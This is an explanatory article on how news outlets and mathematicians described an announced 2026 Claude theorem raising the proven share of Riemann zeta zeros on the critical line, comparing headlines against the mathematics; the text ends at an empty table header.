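# How the press and mathematicians described Claude's August 2026 result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function

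## What Anthropic announced and what the numbers mean

On 10 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude, its large language model, had proved a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians could already prove that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on a certain vertical line. An unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. An Anthropic employee had asked it to attempt a much harder problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which is the conjecture that all of these zeros lie on that line, but Claude did not prove it.

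News outlets described the same theorem in different ways. The Greek technology site Techgear.gr ran a headline about a "historic mathematical achievement", while Scientific American began by saying that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than before. To judge between them, a reader needs to know what the percentage measures and what Anthropic wrote about it.

### The zeta function and its zeros

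For a number *s* larger than 1, the zeta function ζ(*s*) is the sum of the infinite series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ... For example, ζ(2) is about 1.645. The number *s* can also be complex, with a real part and an imaginary part, like a point on a plane whose real part is measured across and imaginary part up. The sum settles to a value only when the real part is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, except at *s* = 1, and the interesting behaviour is in this extension.

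A zero of the function is an input at which its value is 0. Some zeros are easy to find and of little interest. ProofWiki's *Riemann Hypothesis* lists these "trivial" zeros as the negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. There are infinitely many other zeros, called nontrivial, and they all have a real part between 0 and 1. From here on, "zeros" means only the nontrivial ones. The first one above the horizontal axis is 1/2 + 14.1347…*i*, so its real part is one half and its height (its imaginary part) is a little over 14.

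An exact formula links the zeros to the prime numbers. The number of primes up to *x* equals a smooth main term plus a series of ripples, one for each zero, and a zero with real part β adds a ripple that grows roughly like *x* to the power β. The zeros are symmetric about the vertical line at real part 1/2, called the critical line. If there is a zero with real part 0.3, there is another at the same height with real part 0.7, and the second adds a larger ripple. The primes therefore follow the smooth main term most closely if every zero lies on the critical line.

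*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) recounts that Bernhard Riemann sent the Berlin Academy an eight-page memoir on the primes in the autumn of 1859. He called it very probable that all the zeros have real part 1/2, and added that he had not pursued a proof because his immediate purpose did not require one. This conjecture became the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and announced the prize at the Collège de France in Paris on 24 May 2000 (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Problems*). MathWorld gives the reward as $1 million.

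The Riemann hypothesis was still open in August 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude, and that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The proof shows that the true share of zeros on the critical line is 100%. The August reports should be judged by what people could know then, when mathematicians had proved only a minimum for that share.

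### What the percentage measures

Because there are infinitely many zeros, number theorists count those up to a given height, work out what fraction of them they can prove to be on the critical line, and study how that fraction behaves as the height grows without limit. The proven proportion is the largest fraction anyone has proved this way. It is a lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line, not an estimate of that share.

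The gap between the two was already very large before November. MathWorld cites a 2021 computation in which David Platt and Timothy Trudgian rigorously checked every zero up to a great height and found all of them on the line. Nobody had found one off the line. But any computation stops at some height, and infinitely many zeros lie above it, so checking zeros cannot add even one percent to the proven proportion. Raising that proportion requires an argument that works at all heights.

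Consecutive zeros far above any that a computer has checked can be grouped into batches of 1,200. The previous record was five twelfths, or 41.66…%, from Pratt, Robles and colleagues in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*. That meant at least 500 zeros in an average batch had to be on the line. Claude's theorem raises the 500 to 800, and a sharper version raises it to 807. The proof gives no information about the other 393, though we now know that they are on the line as well.

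The theorem is a bit stronger than the headline figure, because it concerns zeros that are also simple. A zero is simple if the function vanishes there only to first order, the way *x* does at 0. If it vanishes the way *x*² does, the zero is double and counts twice. Let *N* be the number of zeros with heights between *T* and 2*T*, counted in this way, and let *N*₁ be the number of them that are both simple and on the critical line. In the revised version of the paper Claude proves that

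*N*₁ ≥ (2/3 − ε) *N*

for any positive ε, however small, once *T* is large enough. The ε is there because the bound holds only in the limit. At any particular height there may be a shortfall, which shrinks rather slowly as *T* increases. The proof is unconditional, meaning that it assumes neither the Riemann hypothesis nor any other unproved statement. This matters here because the American-born number theorist Hugh Montgomery had already obtained the same two thirds for simple zeros in 1973, but only by assuming the hypothesis.

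Anthropic's figure of 67.2% and the figure of two thirds (66.7%) are both correct, and reports that give one do not contradict reports that give the other. The two figures come from optimised and plain versions of the same theorem. Claude's argument examines the zeros using a test function, a curve that can be chosen freely within certain limits. The proportion it proves is 2 − *R*, where *R* depends only on the chosen curve. A flat curve has *R* = 4/3, which gives two thirds. A piece of a cosine wave, which Montgomery and a colleague named Taylor had used in the 1970s, has *R* ≈ 1.3275, which gives 0.6725, and no other curve of this kind gives a higher proportion.

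Anthropic evidently rounded both figures down, since 5/12 would ordinarily round to 41.7%. Rounding down is correct for a lower bound, because the result proves "at least 67.2%" but not "at least 67.3%".

The paper also shows that at least five sixths of the zeros are distinct, where the earlier record was 66.03%, and that the bounds carry over to the Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function. Anthropic announced only the number that needs the least explanation, leaving out both of these results and the fact that the zeros on the line are simple.

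### The post of 10 August

The coverage drew on Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which focuses on the model and presents the theorem as evidence of what it can do. The title reflects that focus and doesn't mention Riemann, an understated choice for a company with a new result about the zeta function.

By the second paragraph of its announcement, Anthropic had told readers that Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis and "didn't succeed", though it "unexpectedly made strides on a related problem". The third paragraph gives the two percentages. In the fifth, before explaining any of the mathematics, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. All of this is in the introduction, so any report that Claude had solved the hypothesis, or was about to, contradicted the plain wording of the announcement.

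The introduction is less careful in one phrase, where Anthropic describes the bound as being on the "fraction of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis". A number theorist will read this as shorthand for "lie on the critical line", but strictly speaking a single zero cannot satisfy the hypothesis, which is a claim about all the zeros. Because two percentages come right after the phrase, a hurried reader could think that the hypothesis had been 41.6% proved and was now 67.2% proved. That reading is wrong, because even a proven proportion of 100% would not prove the hypothesis. There could still be exceptions too sparse to affect the limit.

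The post words this better a few paragraphs later, where Anthropic correctly describes the task as finding a minimum proportion of zeros that are on the line. But the same sentence says mathematicians have gradually increased a "known constant proportion", which is confusing because only the bound on the proportion has gone up. The post never says that the remaining third might also be on the line. For that, a reporter had to open the paper, which is more than thirty pages long and mostly formulas. In it, Claude wrote that the results "have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis in either direction". This is much blunter than the post's "we don't expect", and it would have been useful in the introduction.

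Other parts of the post are also modest. Anthropic credited the earlier work on which Claude's result "draws heavily" and said that part of the calculation would not surprise specialists. It also thanked two outside experts for examining the paper and disclosed that they had done so on short notice.

The story of how Claude found the result is far easier to retell than a bound on a limiting proportion, so a journalist with an hour to file will naturally tell it. It starts with an "unreasonable challenge" and a million-dollar bounty. Claude tries 650 ideas, and none of them works. A staff member who is not a mathematician keeps sending it messages such as "believe in yourself", and it eventually finds something that nobody had asked for. Anthropic added that "even Claude was surprised". None of this is false as far as the record of the run goes, but it has no bearing on how important the theorem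 is.

Right after conceding that the techniques were unlikely to prove the hypothesis, Anthropic presented the work as the latest example of how quickly AI models' mathematical abilities are progressing. The main text ends with a broader claim about AI in general: "Perhaps Claude, like many of us, underestimates the rate of AI progress." One theorem is weak evidence for a claim about a rate, which needs at least two points in time. The post gives a second only in a footnote, where Anthropic mentions that similar encouragement had helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem.

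The remark has held up very well as a forecast, since a proof of the full hypothesis followed in little more than three months, but it did not make the August theorem any stronger. The post gave readers some reason to be excited about AI. Anyone who concluded from it that most of the Riemann hypothesis was now proved had misread it, though the word "satisfy" made that mistake slightly easier.

On balance, the post was restrained about the mathematics and much less so about the trend. Reporters could honestly open their stories in very different ways, depending on whether they took the theorem or the model to be the news, but they could not honestly use the post to report that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved or partly solved.

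### Four days in August

The first reports appeared quickly. Both articles mentioned at the start came out before Anthropic replaced the paper with a revised version, so their writers worked from the original post, with its original credits.

- **Monday 10 August:** Anthropic publishes its post, and the first version of Claude's paper carries the same date.
- **Tuesday 11 August:** Techgear.gr publishes its report of a historic achievement.
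- **Wednesday 12 August:** the magazine publishes Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.
- **Thursday 13 August:** Anthropic updates the post with a paper that Claude had revised to make the proof clearer and to add historical context. The new version has 11 August on its first page, and its title now includes the word "simple".

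## Reports that called it a historic achievement or a breakthrough

Techgear.gr called the result a "historic mathematical achievement" in the headline of a Greek article by Christos Elpidis. In the page description, which may appear in search results and link previews, the site called it a "historic discovery" and tied it to the Riemann hypothesis. In the summary, Elpidis reported significant progress on the hypothesis but said that Claude had not fully proved it.

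The article does not say that anyone had solved the hypothesis, and a reader who finished the summary would know that it was still open. But saying that Claude had not "fully" proved it suggests that Claude had proved part of it. That wording would be accurate for a conjecture that can be proved in parts, for example if a mathematician had proved it for all even numbers but not for odd ones. The proven proportion of zeros isn't a part of the Riemann hypothesis in that sense, because the theorem doesn't identify which zeros it covers.

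In Elpidis's defence, Anthropic's own phrase about zeros that "satisfy the Riemann hypothesis" can be read the same way. The bound is also a weaker version of Riemann's conjecture, with "at least two thirds" in place of "all". "Progress on the hypothesis" is a loose description of that, but a reporter filing within a day has little time to check how accurate it is.

### The inference about architecture

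Elpidis's strongest conclusion concerns the machine: that the result shows the model's architecture can advance number theory at the highest academic level.

A model's architecture is the design of its neural network, meaning what layers it has, how they connect and what operation each one performs. Training then sets the billions of numbers inside that design. In its post, Anthropic did not describe the research version's architecture or say whether it differs from that of earlier Claude models. To credit the architecture with the theorem, one would want to compare at least two models that differ in architecture and little else, working on the same problem with the same budget, but there was only one model here.

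If anything, the record of the run is slight evidence against this. All 650 failed ideas came from a first attempt. On the second, the model coordinated about 60 subagents (further instances of itself, each with part of the task) for a day and a half and found the theorem. Anthropic says the same research version made both attempts, so its architecture can't explain why only the second worked. The differences were the amount of work, the way Claude organised it, and whatever luck there is in a search like this. Elpidis may have meant "architecture" loosely, for the whole arrangement of subagents. That would be closer to the facts, though one failure followed by one success is still weak evidence.

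The rest of the sentence is easier to defend. The theorem is an example of what the sentence says AI can do, and one example is enough to justify "can". "The highest academic level" is at least arguable, given what specialists said about the theorem. Elpidis also wrote that the mathematical community had validated the theorem, which is a generous description of two outside experts examining the paper on short notice.

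Elpidis's conclusion leaves out the mathematicians. Anthropic drew a more modest one from the same run, writing that models like Claude "can extend the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas".

### "Breakthrough on"

Several other outlets used "breakthrough" or "advance" rather than "historic". One of the plainest examples is *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), which Aminu Abdullahi wrote for the technology site eWeek. Its sister publication Channel Insider, a trade site for companies that resell IT products, reprinted the article on 17 August. The only 167-year-old problem in the story is the Riemann hypothesis, so the headline describes a breakthrough on the hypothesis itself.

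Abdullahi also attributed the word "breakthrough" to Anthropic. The Channel Insider article opens by reporting that, according to the company, one of its models "stumbled into a mathematical breakthrough", and later attributes to Anthropic an explanation of where "the breakthrough" came from. The company's post uses the word "strides" but not "breakthrough". A reader of the article would reasonably but wrongly conclude that Anthropic had boasted of a breakthrough.

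The body of the article is more careful than its headline. Abdullahi wrote that Claude did not prove the hypothesis and quoted in full Anthropic's statement that it didn't expect these techniques to do so. But the article also calls the result only "potentially new" and says its importance depends on whether the proof holds up, a few paragraphs after mentioning that Claude had produced a version that a computer can check. The article therefore understates how solid the theorem is, while the headline overstates what it is about. The headline's error reaches far more people, because many don't read the rest of the article.

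The Chinese-language news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng) similarly announced in *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破* (2026) that a mysterious internal model at Anthropic had made a breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis. The writer, under the name AI寒武纪 ("AI Cambrian"), repeated this in the first line as something Anthropic had "just announced", but acknowledged two short paragraphs later that Claude did not prove the hypothesis. The rest is mostly close to a translation of Anthropic's post, including the awkward phrase about zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

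Near the top, the article adds a comparison that isn't in the post. Claude raised the proven proportion by 25.6 percentage points, while mathematicians had raised it by only 0.8 points in the previous 37 years. This is the article's best argument for the word "breakthrough", but it supports a breakthrough on the bound, not on the hypothesis, as the headline has it. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) ran the same text under the same headline, *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破*, so the wording also reached readers who follow markets more than mathematics.

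Less than an hour before the breakthrough article that morning, Ifeng (凤凰网) had published another on the same announcement, *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，数学家却看懵了* (2026). Its headline translates roughly as "Claude takes on the Riemann hypothesis and fails, but mathematicians are stunned". The two writers had the same facts and reported the same percentages, but one led with the failure described in Anthropic's second paragraph and the other with the strides described there.

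The Spanish news agency Europa Press used a milder adjective. Its *Un modelo inédito de Anthropic logra un avance significativo* (2026) describes a "significant advance", which is uncontroversial, but the headline places that advance "in one of the greatest unsolved mathematical problems". The agency also dated the announcement to Sunday, when it was made on Monday. Four weeks later, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) summed up the theorem in one sentence as a major improvement on "decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis", a problem with a $1 million prize. This is imprecise, because the decades-old work was on the share of zeros, and the prize is not for that.

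In all of these headlines and summaries, the adjective matters less than which problem the advance is said to be on. The choice between "significant", "major" and "historic" is partly a matter of taste, and an editor can defend any of them, but the problem is a matter of fact. Scientific American, which opened by denying any progress on the Riemann hypothesis, printed under its headline that Claude had made "significant progress on a related problem". Elpidis's summary also reported significant progress, but on the hypothesis itself, which is a different claim.

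### An investor's ranking

Deedy Das, a venture investor, made the strongest claim about the mathematics. According to the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, he thought the result was probably the most significant advance in analytic number theory since 2013. Analytic number theory uses the tools of calculus to study whole numbers, especially primes.

The year points to Yitang Zhang, whose theorem on the gaps between consecutive primes Purdue University's *Mathematics alum Yitang Zhang proves centuries old problem* (2013) called "spectacular". Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed distance, whereas Claude improved a number that was already well above zero. That doesn't settle which is the greater feat, but by naming 2013 Das had already conceded first place to Zhang and was comparing Claude's result only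 with later ones.

There is at least one serious rival, a 2024 result by Larry Guth and James Maynard. It improved Albert Ingham's 1940 limit on how many zeros can have a real part of about 3/4. Such zeros, if they existed, would be well off the critical line and would cause especially large ripples in the distribution of primes. A tighter limit on their number gives sharper theorems about primes, and Maynard told Quanta Magazine (2024) that "lots of headline results about prime numbers" had been stuck because of these zeros.

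Claude's bound leaves up to a third of the zeros unaccounted for and puts no new limit on how far from the line they could be, so their ripples could be as large as before. The 2024 result looks more significant if we judge by what we learn from it about primes, but Das's view is defensible if we judge by how far a much-studied record moved. 36Kr relayed the claim without saying how significance was measured, which leaves "most significant" with little meaning.

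Maynard, who co-authored the rival result and was well placed to assess Claude's, praised the theorem to Scientific American but did not rank it against any other work.

Das is not a number theorist. Menlo Ventures' *Deedy Das* describes him as an engineer and product leader who helped build the AI company Glean before becoming a partner at Menlo, an investment firm. Menlo owns part of Anthropic. Its stake was worth about $14 billion in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. That is more than four times the $3 billion in the title, which was the most Menlo had raised in its 50 years.

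Das has closer ties to Anthropic than an ordinary partner does. According to INSEAD's profile *Deedy Das*, the investor co-leads the $100 million Anthology Fund with Anthropic and works closely with the company. When Anthropic launched the fund with Menlo, it said that startups the fund backs would receive $25,000 in free credits for Anthropic's models. None of this makes the claim about number theory false, and Das may well have been sincerely excited, as many people were. But a reader who takes the claim for the verdict of a detached expert has been misled about both Das's expertise and detachment.

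### The case for the strong words

There is a good argument for calling the result a historic achievement or a breakthrough, and it doesn't depend on any confusion about the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians had worked for generations to raise the proven proportion, and by 2026 they were gaining fractions of a percentage point at a time. The theorem raised it by a large amount in one step. Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to supply one. Longer calculations and more computing time can also break a record, but a large jump achieved that way would be less interesting.

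The argument was also found by a machine. The paper's first page lists Claude as the author, and a note there credits it with both the argument and its verification. Anthropic has an obvious motive to print such a note, but some of the working is public. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is an annotated transcript of one subagent, labelled E2, that worked for about three and a half hours on the night of 3–4 August. The Claude instance running the session, not a human, wrote the subagent's instructions.

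E2's task involved a quadratic form, which assigns a number to each test function. Zeros on the critical line produce directions in which the form is positive, and zeros off the line produce directions in which it is negative. E2 was supposed to use the negative directions (the "negative index") to limit the zeros off the line, but found that this didn't work. It then used the same form the other way around and reached what the title calls the one-half result, a forerunner of the two-thirds theorem, by a route that its instructions had not suggested. None of the 53 tool calls it made in that time used the network, so it wasn't looking up the answer.

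The transcript is limited as evidence because Anthropic wrote the introduction that interprets it and the export leaves out the model's thinking text. We can see what E2 did and reported, but not how it got from the dead end to the new route. Still, the transcript is much better evidence that the model was creative than the company's word alone. Nobody had given Claude this problem, and it found the bound after setting out to prove something else. That fits a remark by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems".

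The outlets that called the result historic did so largely because an AI had written the proof. If a human number theorist had proved the same theorem, specialists would have been excited, and a science magazine or two would probably have covered it. A Greek technology site or a newsletter for IT resellers would have been very unlikely to do so.

### Three claims in one word

"Historic" can mean that the theorem is a landmark in number theory, that AI had reached a new stage, or that the Riemann hypothesis itself had given way a little. The reports combine these claims differently:

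| Report | Number theory | AI | The Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techgear.gr | Historic achievement | The architecture can advance number theory | Significant progress, though not "fully" proved |
| Channel Insider | Breakthrough, if it holds up | AI is moving towards taking part in research | Breakthrough in the headline, denied a proof in the body |
| Ifeng, breakthrough article | Far larger gain than in the previous 37 years | Repeats Anthropic's remark on the rate of progress | Breakthrough in the headline and first line |
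| Europa Press, headline | Significant advance | None | Places the advance in the unsolved problem |
| Axios | Major improvement | One of several recent examples | Major improvement on "work on" it |
| Das, via 36Kr | Probably the most significant since 2013 | None | None |

The claim about number theory was hard to assess in a day, because a theorem usually becomes a landmark when other people build on it. Even careful writers overstated it. 冷眸 (2026), in *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界*, wrote a sober account for the Chinese business site Huxiu, but the headline describes the bound as dormant for decades, while the text dates the previous record to 2020. In August, writers could safely say that the improvement was large and that some of the best people in the field admired it. The record became obsolete 102 days later, when Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis, but that is no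 reason to think less of those who admired the argument.

Whether the August theorem was a first for AI depends on what was supposed to be new, because AI had already made headlines with a famous problem. On 19 July, about three weeks earlier, a Claude model worked on the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge then announced a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that experts considered that a milestone. A counterexample is a single object that anyone can check with algebra, whereas the August theorem needed an argument covering infinitely many zeros. Scientific American made the narrower claim, which is easier to defend, that the theorem was AI's first major advance on the primes.

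Whatever was historic about the result for AI also soon stopped being new. Axios's review of the field on 8 September focused on OpenAI's new model, which had produced results in areas from group theory to lattice cryptography, and mentioned Claude's theorem in a bullet point further down. The August result looks more like one step in a very rapid series of advances than the start of one.

The tone of a report is a poor guide to how accurately it describes the result's connection to the Riemann hypothesis. Das made the grandest claim in the table but did not mention the hypothesis in it. Europa Press used one of the mildest adjectives but described the result as an advance on the unsolved problem itself, which Claude's own paper contradicts. Channel Insider had accurate wording available in the sentence under its headline, which said the model produced a result "while attempting to solve"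 the hypothesis.

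## Reports that began by saying the hypothesis was not solved

On 12 August, Scientific American published an article by its reporter Joseph Howlett under the headline "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem" (titled *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* in the browser tab). In his first two sentences, Howlett wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, and that "neither humans nor artificial intelligence" had made progress on it.

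The headline says that Claude did not solve the hypothesis, which nobody who had read Anthropic's post could dispute. The opening goes further and says that Claude made no progress on it, which is partly a matter of judgement. Elpidis, at Techgear.gr, in effect accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

But in the article's third sentence, Howlett wrote that AI "did just make its first major advance toward the problem's subject matter", meaning the distribution of prime numbers. This is a little generous, because the abstract of Claude's paper gives results only about zeros: how many are simple and on the critical line, and how many are distinct. The zeros determine how the primes are distributed, so the subject is broadly the same, but the theorem doesn't give a better count of the primes. "An advance on the zeros of the zeta function" would have been exact but meaningless to most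 of the magazine's readers.

After that, the article is mostly favourable. Howlett argues in only two of its twelve paragraphs, the first and the ninth, that the result did not advance the hypothesis. Four paragraphs contain praise. In the second, Howlett credits the paper with "significant progress" and ends, "Mathematicians are impressed." In the third, James Maynard of Oxford, whose theorem about the zeros came up in the last section, praises the result. The article closes with more approval from Andrew Sutherland and Maynard. The remaining paragraphs explain the zeta function or describe the run.

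The deck reads that Claude "couldn't pull that off", referring to the proof and the $1 million, "but it made significant progress on a related problem". Anthropic used very similar wording in the second paragraph of its post, writing that Claude "made strides on a related problem". The magazine and the company agreed on the facts, but the magazine opened with the denial and the company did not.

### Whom the headline corrects

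A headline that begins with "No" suggests that somebody had said yes. Howlett did not name anyone who had.

Anthropic had said that it did not have a proof, but because the headline names the company, someone who read only the headline could easily think it had claimed one. At the end of the article, Howlett reported Maynard's view that the company's post was "remarkably restrained". The title in the browser tab and the web address has "AI" instead of "Anthropic's AI", which removes most of the headline's unfair suggestion.

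Howlett's target could have been another outlet, but none of the August reports from Techgear.gr, Ifeng, Europa Press, Channel Insider or TechSpot announced a solution. The closest was the 凤凰网 (Ifeng) headline of 11 August about a breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis, and its writer conceded within a few lines that Claude had not proved it. Somebody on social media may have announced a proof, but Howlett didn't cite such a post.

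The headline was most likely meant to correct a guess that readers might make for themselves, rather than a claim that someone had made. Howlett attributed the potential confusion to the similarity between the two problems, writing that the one Claude worked on "sounds so similar to the Riemann hypothesis that it's a bit misleading". A Claude model had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture only three weeks earlier, so anyone who glimpsed "Claude" and "Riemann hypothesis" in the same link might reasonably have wondered whether Claude had settled another famous problem.

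The headline was useful to readers who suspected a proof, but it covered only what had not happened. Readers who had never suspected one learned nothing about the theorem until they reached the subheading.

The August headline saying that the hypothesis was not solved stayed true for exactly 100 days, until Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported for the technology site Futurism that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. By 1 December, Cook (2026) could write in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians now had the generalized form of the hypothesis too and had turned to the next conjecture up. These later developments help explain why an editor thought in August that readers needed to be told the hypothesis was still unsolved.

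### "A step closer" in 2024

Two years earlier, the same magazine had been much more encouraging about a different theorem on the zeros. Scientific American's *The Biggest Problem in Mathematics Is Finally a Step Closer to Being Solved*, which MIT News attributes to Manon Bischoff, reported the 2024 result by Larry Guth and Maynard.

Both articles make clear that the hypothesis was still open. Bischoff quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who called the 2024 work "a remarkable breakthrough" but "still very far from fully resolving this conjecture". That caution appears in the third paragraph, under a headline about getting closer, whereas in 2026 it was in the headline. The mathematics accounts for only part of the change.

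Guth and Maynard's 2024 theorem lowered the limit on how many zeros can lie far to the right of the critical line. Bischoff explained that the hope behind this kind of work is to keep lowering the number of zeros permitted off the line until it reaches none. Doing that everywhere off the line would prove the hypothesis. Claude's result instead raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the line. That approach cannot prove the hypothesis, even in principle, because a proportion of 100% would still leave room for exceptions.

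The 2024 theorem also gives part of what the hypothesis would imply about primes. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in every ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Mathematicians want to know how short a stretch of numbers near *x* can be and still contain about that proportion of primes. Before 2024, they could prove this for almost all stretches longer than about *x* to the power 1/6. Guth and Maynard lowered the exponent to 2/15.

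Near 10³⁰, for example, this shortens the stretch from about 100,000 numbers to about 10,000, if we ignore the small corrections in such theorems. About one number in 69 is prime at that height, so the shorter stretch should contain about 145 primes. The Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent to 0. By that measure, Guth and Maynard went a fifth of the way from the old exponent to 0. The abstract of Claude's paper contains no comparable statement about primes.

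So a more optimistic headline was fair in 2024, but "finally a step closer" was more optimistic than the article's evidence supported. Going a fifth of the way on one consequence of the hypothesis isn't going a fifth of the way to a proof, and Tao, the most prominent expert in the article, had said how far off a proof was. If improving a partial result counts as a step closer even when a proof is still remote, then Claude's theorem could count as one too. The magazine seems to have used a looser standard for "closer" in 2024 than Howlett did in 2026.

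Different people may have had different standards. Bischoff's article first appeared in the German magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft, and Scientific American reproduced it. Howlett wrote directly for Scientific American, and Lee Billings edited the piece. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so it's hard to know whose taste either headline reflects.

The popular science site IFLScience also described the theorem this way in Spalding (2024), *A Million Dollar Math Puzzle Just Got A Little Bit Closer*. Spalding, who has a doctorate in mathematics, wrote in the text that the new work was "very unlikely" to settle the whole hypothesis. The article appeared in August 2024, after Scientific American's, so the earlier headline may have influenced the later one. A simpler explanation is that "closer" lets editors connect a little-known theorem with a well-known problem without saying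 that anyone solved the problem.

AI's involvement probably doesn't explain the magazine's tone either, because it was enthusiastic about the next big AI result. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Clay Mathematics Institute's problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, whose headline continued "The field will never be the same", began by suggesting that this might be the biggest day in mathematics in at least two decades.

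The magazine's August headline said AI "didn't just solve" one prize problem, and its September headline said, in similar words, that AI "may have just solved" another. The magazine was willing to celebrate an AI for solving a prize problem, so a general dislike of AI mathematics doesn't explain the August headline. The September article was still critical in places, reporting a bitter dispute over credit and explaining that some experts may regard the solution as a loophole.

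AI probably mattered in a less direct way. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the company put the request in the first paragraph of its post, so the failed attempt was part of the news in 2026. There was no comparable failure to report in 2024, because nobody had asked Guth and Maynard to prove the hypothesis.

The magazine also had reasons to be wary. In the last paragraph, Howlett linked to two of its earlier stories, one about experts who accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematical results and one about a declaration by mathematicians who wanted to limit the use of AI. With those stories still recent, an editor might well put the caveat first.

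Three headlines are limited evidence. A better test would need the magazine's coverage of a human advance on the same proportion of zeros. But if Guth and Maynard had proved the two-thirds theorem in 2024, the magazine might well have called that a step closer too.

### A failed attempt, and something new

The technology site TechSpot published *Anthropic's Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis and found something new instead* on 13 August. A reader can tell from the word "instead" that the attempt failed. The writer, Skye Jacobs, said so outright in the first paragraph and in the second called the result "a step forward on a related problem". The headline is the most accurate of those on the August theorem. It is vague about what the new thing was, but it doesn't attach the advance to the wrong problem or correct a claim that nobody is known to have made.

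The subheading makes a bolder claim, that the result "appears to offer a genuinely new idea in number theory". This looks like a blend of two sentences Maynard gave Scientific American, one containing "new real idea" and the other "genuinely". Jacobs kept Maynard's hedge, changing "seems" to "appears", but readers can't tell from the subheading alone that this is one mathematician's opinion.

Much of Jacobs's article relies on Howlett's. It links the new percentage to Scientific American rather than Anthropic, and its remarks from Maynard and Sutherland had appeared in Howlett's article the day before. Sutherland's remark also appeared in Axios on 8 September. Readers who saw it in all three outlets might have thought that reporters kept hearing the same thing from mathematicians, but the outlets were all printing the same sentence.

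Jacobs's article also gives the wrong reason why a higher percentage doesn't prove the hypothesis. It says exceptions could exist "without changing the results of any finite calculation", which is true when computers check zeros one after another. But Claude's theorem is not a finite calculation, because it covers infinitely many zeros at once. It falls short of a proof because exceptions can be too rare to affect a percentage, as Howlett had correctly explained.

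The bluntest headline about the failure came from the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, which said that Claude took on the hypothesis and failed, but that mathematicians were stunned. APPSO published the report on 凤凰网 (Ifeng) at 6:52 on the morning of 11 August, more than a day before Scientific American published its own. The text opens with an exclamation that means something like "This is outrageous!", and the third paragraph puts "the most important thing first", which is that Claude did not really prove the hypothesis.

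A subheading asked whether Claude had really knocked a large piece off the hypothesis's "health bar", the bar in a video game that shows how much strength an opponent has left. The writer answered that readers should on no account take the hypothesis to be 67.2% complete or think that only a "last 32.8%" remains. The writer added that research is not a progress bar in a game.

APPSO's warning is the most useful in the early coverage because the writer spelled out the wrong sum and told readers not to do it. Anthropic had made that mistake easier by writing about zeros that "satisfy the Riemann hypothesis". Reporting only that Claude hadn't proved the hypothesis doesn't prevent the mistake, since a reader can believe that a problem is unsolved and also that it is two thirds solved. Howlett's opening denial of any progress does rule it out, but doesn't explain what is wrong with the arithmetic.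 The APPSO writer still found the jump from 41.6% impressive as an improvement on a related problem, which is fair.

The second half of the headline has much less support. APPSO named four mathematicians who had examined the paper: Alpöge and Ralph Furman, who work for Anthropic, and the outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston. The article doesn't say whether any of them was stunned or how else they reacted, and it quotes no mathematicians. In comments published the next day, Maynard, a specialist, sounded impressed but quite composed.

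APPSO exaggerated Anthropic's caution, reporting that the company was well aware the result was still "十万八千里", an idiom for an immense distance, from an AI proof of the hypothesis. Anthropic had said only that it didn't expect these particular techniques to lead to a proof. It hadn't said how far AI was from finding one using other methods.

The headline on the Chinese business site Huxiu begins with the same words as APPSO's, saying that Claude took on the hypothesis and failed. Huxiu's is more informative because it then names the result, a new lower bound, while APPSO's goes on to mention stunned mathematicians.

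### Where each report put the denial

By September the failed attempt had become an anecdote. Axios mentioned that "an initial run failed" while making a point about how informally people use these models, and said Claude had improved a "Riemann-related bound".

The reports below differ in how early they state that the hypothesis was still unproved, and stating this early did not guarantee an accurate description of the result. Europa Press called the problem unsolved in the headline that announced Claude's advance on it. Channel Insider did not plainly deny a proof until its third paragraph, where it also accurately described the result as a better bound for a closely related question. The Ifeng article about a breakthrough has the headline that differs most from its text.

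| Report | Date (2026) | Headline claim | Where the reader first learns that the hypothesis was not proved | What the report calls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
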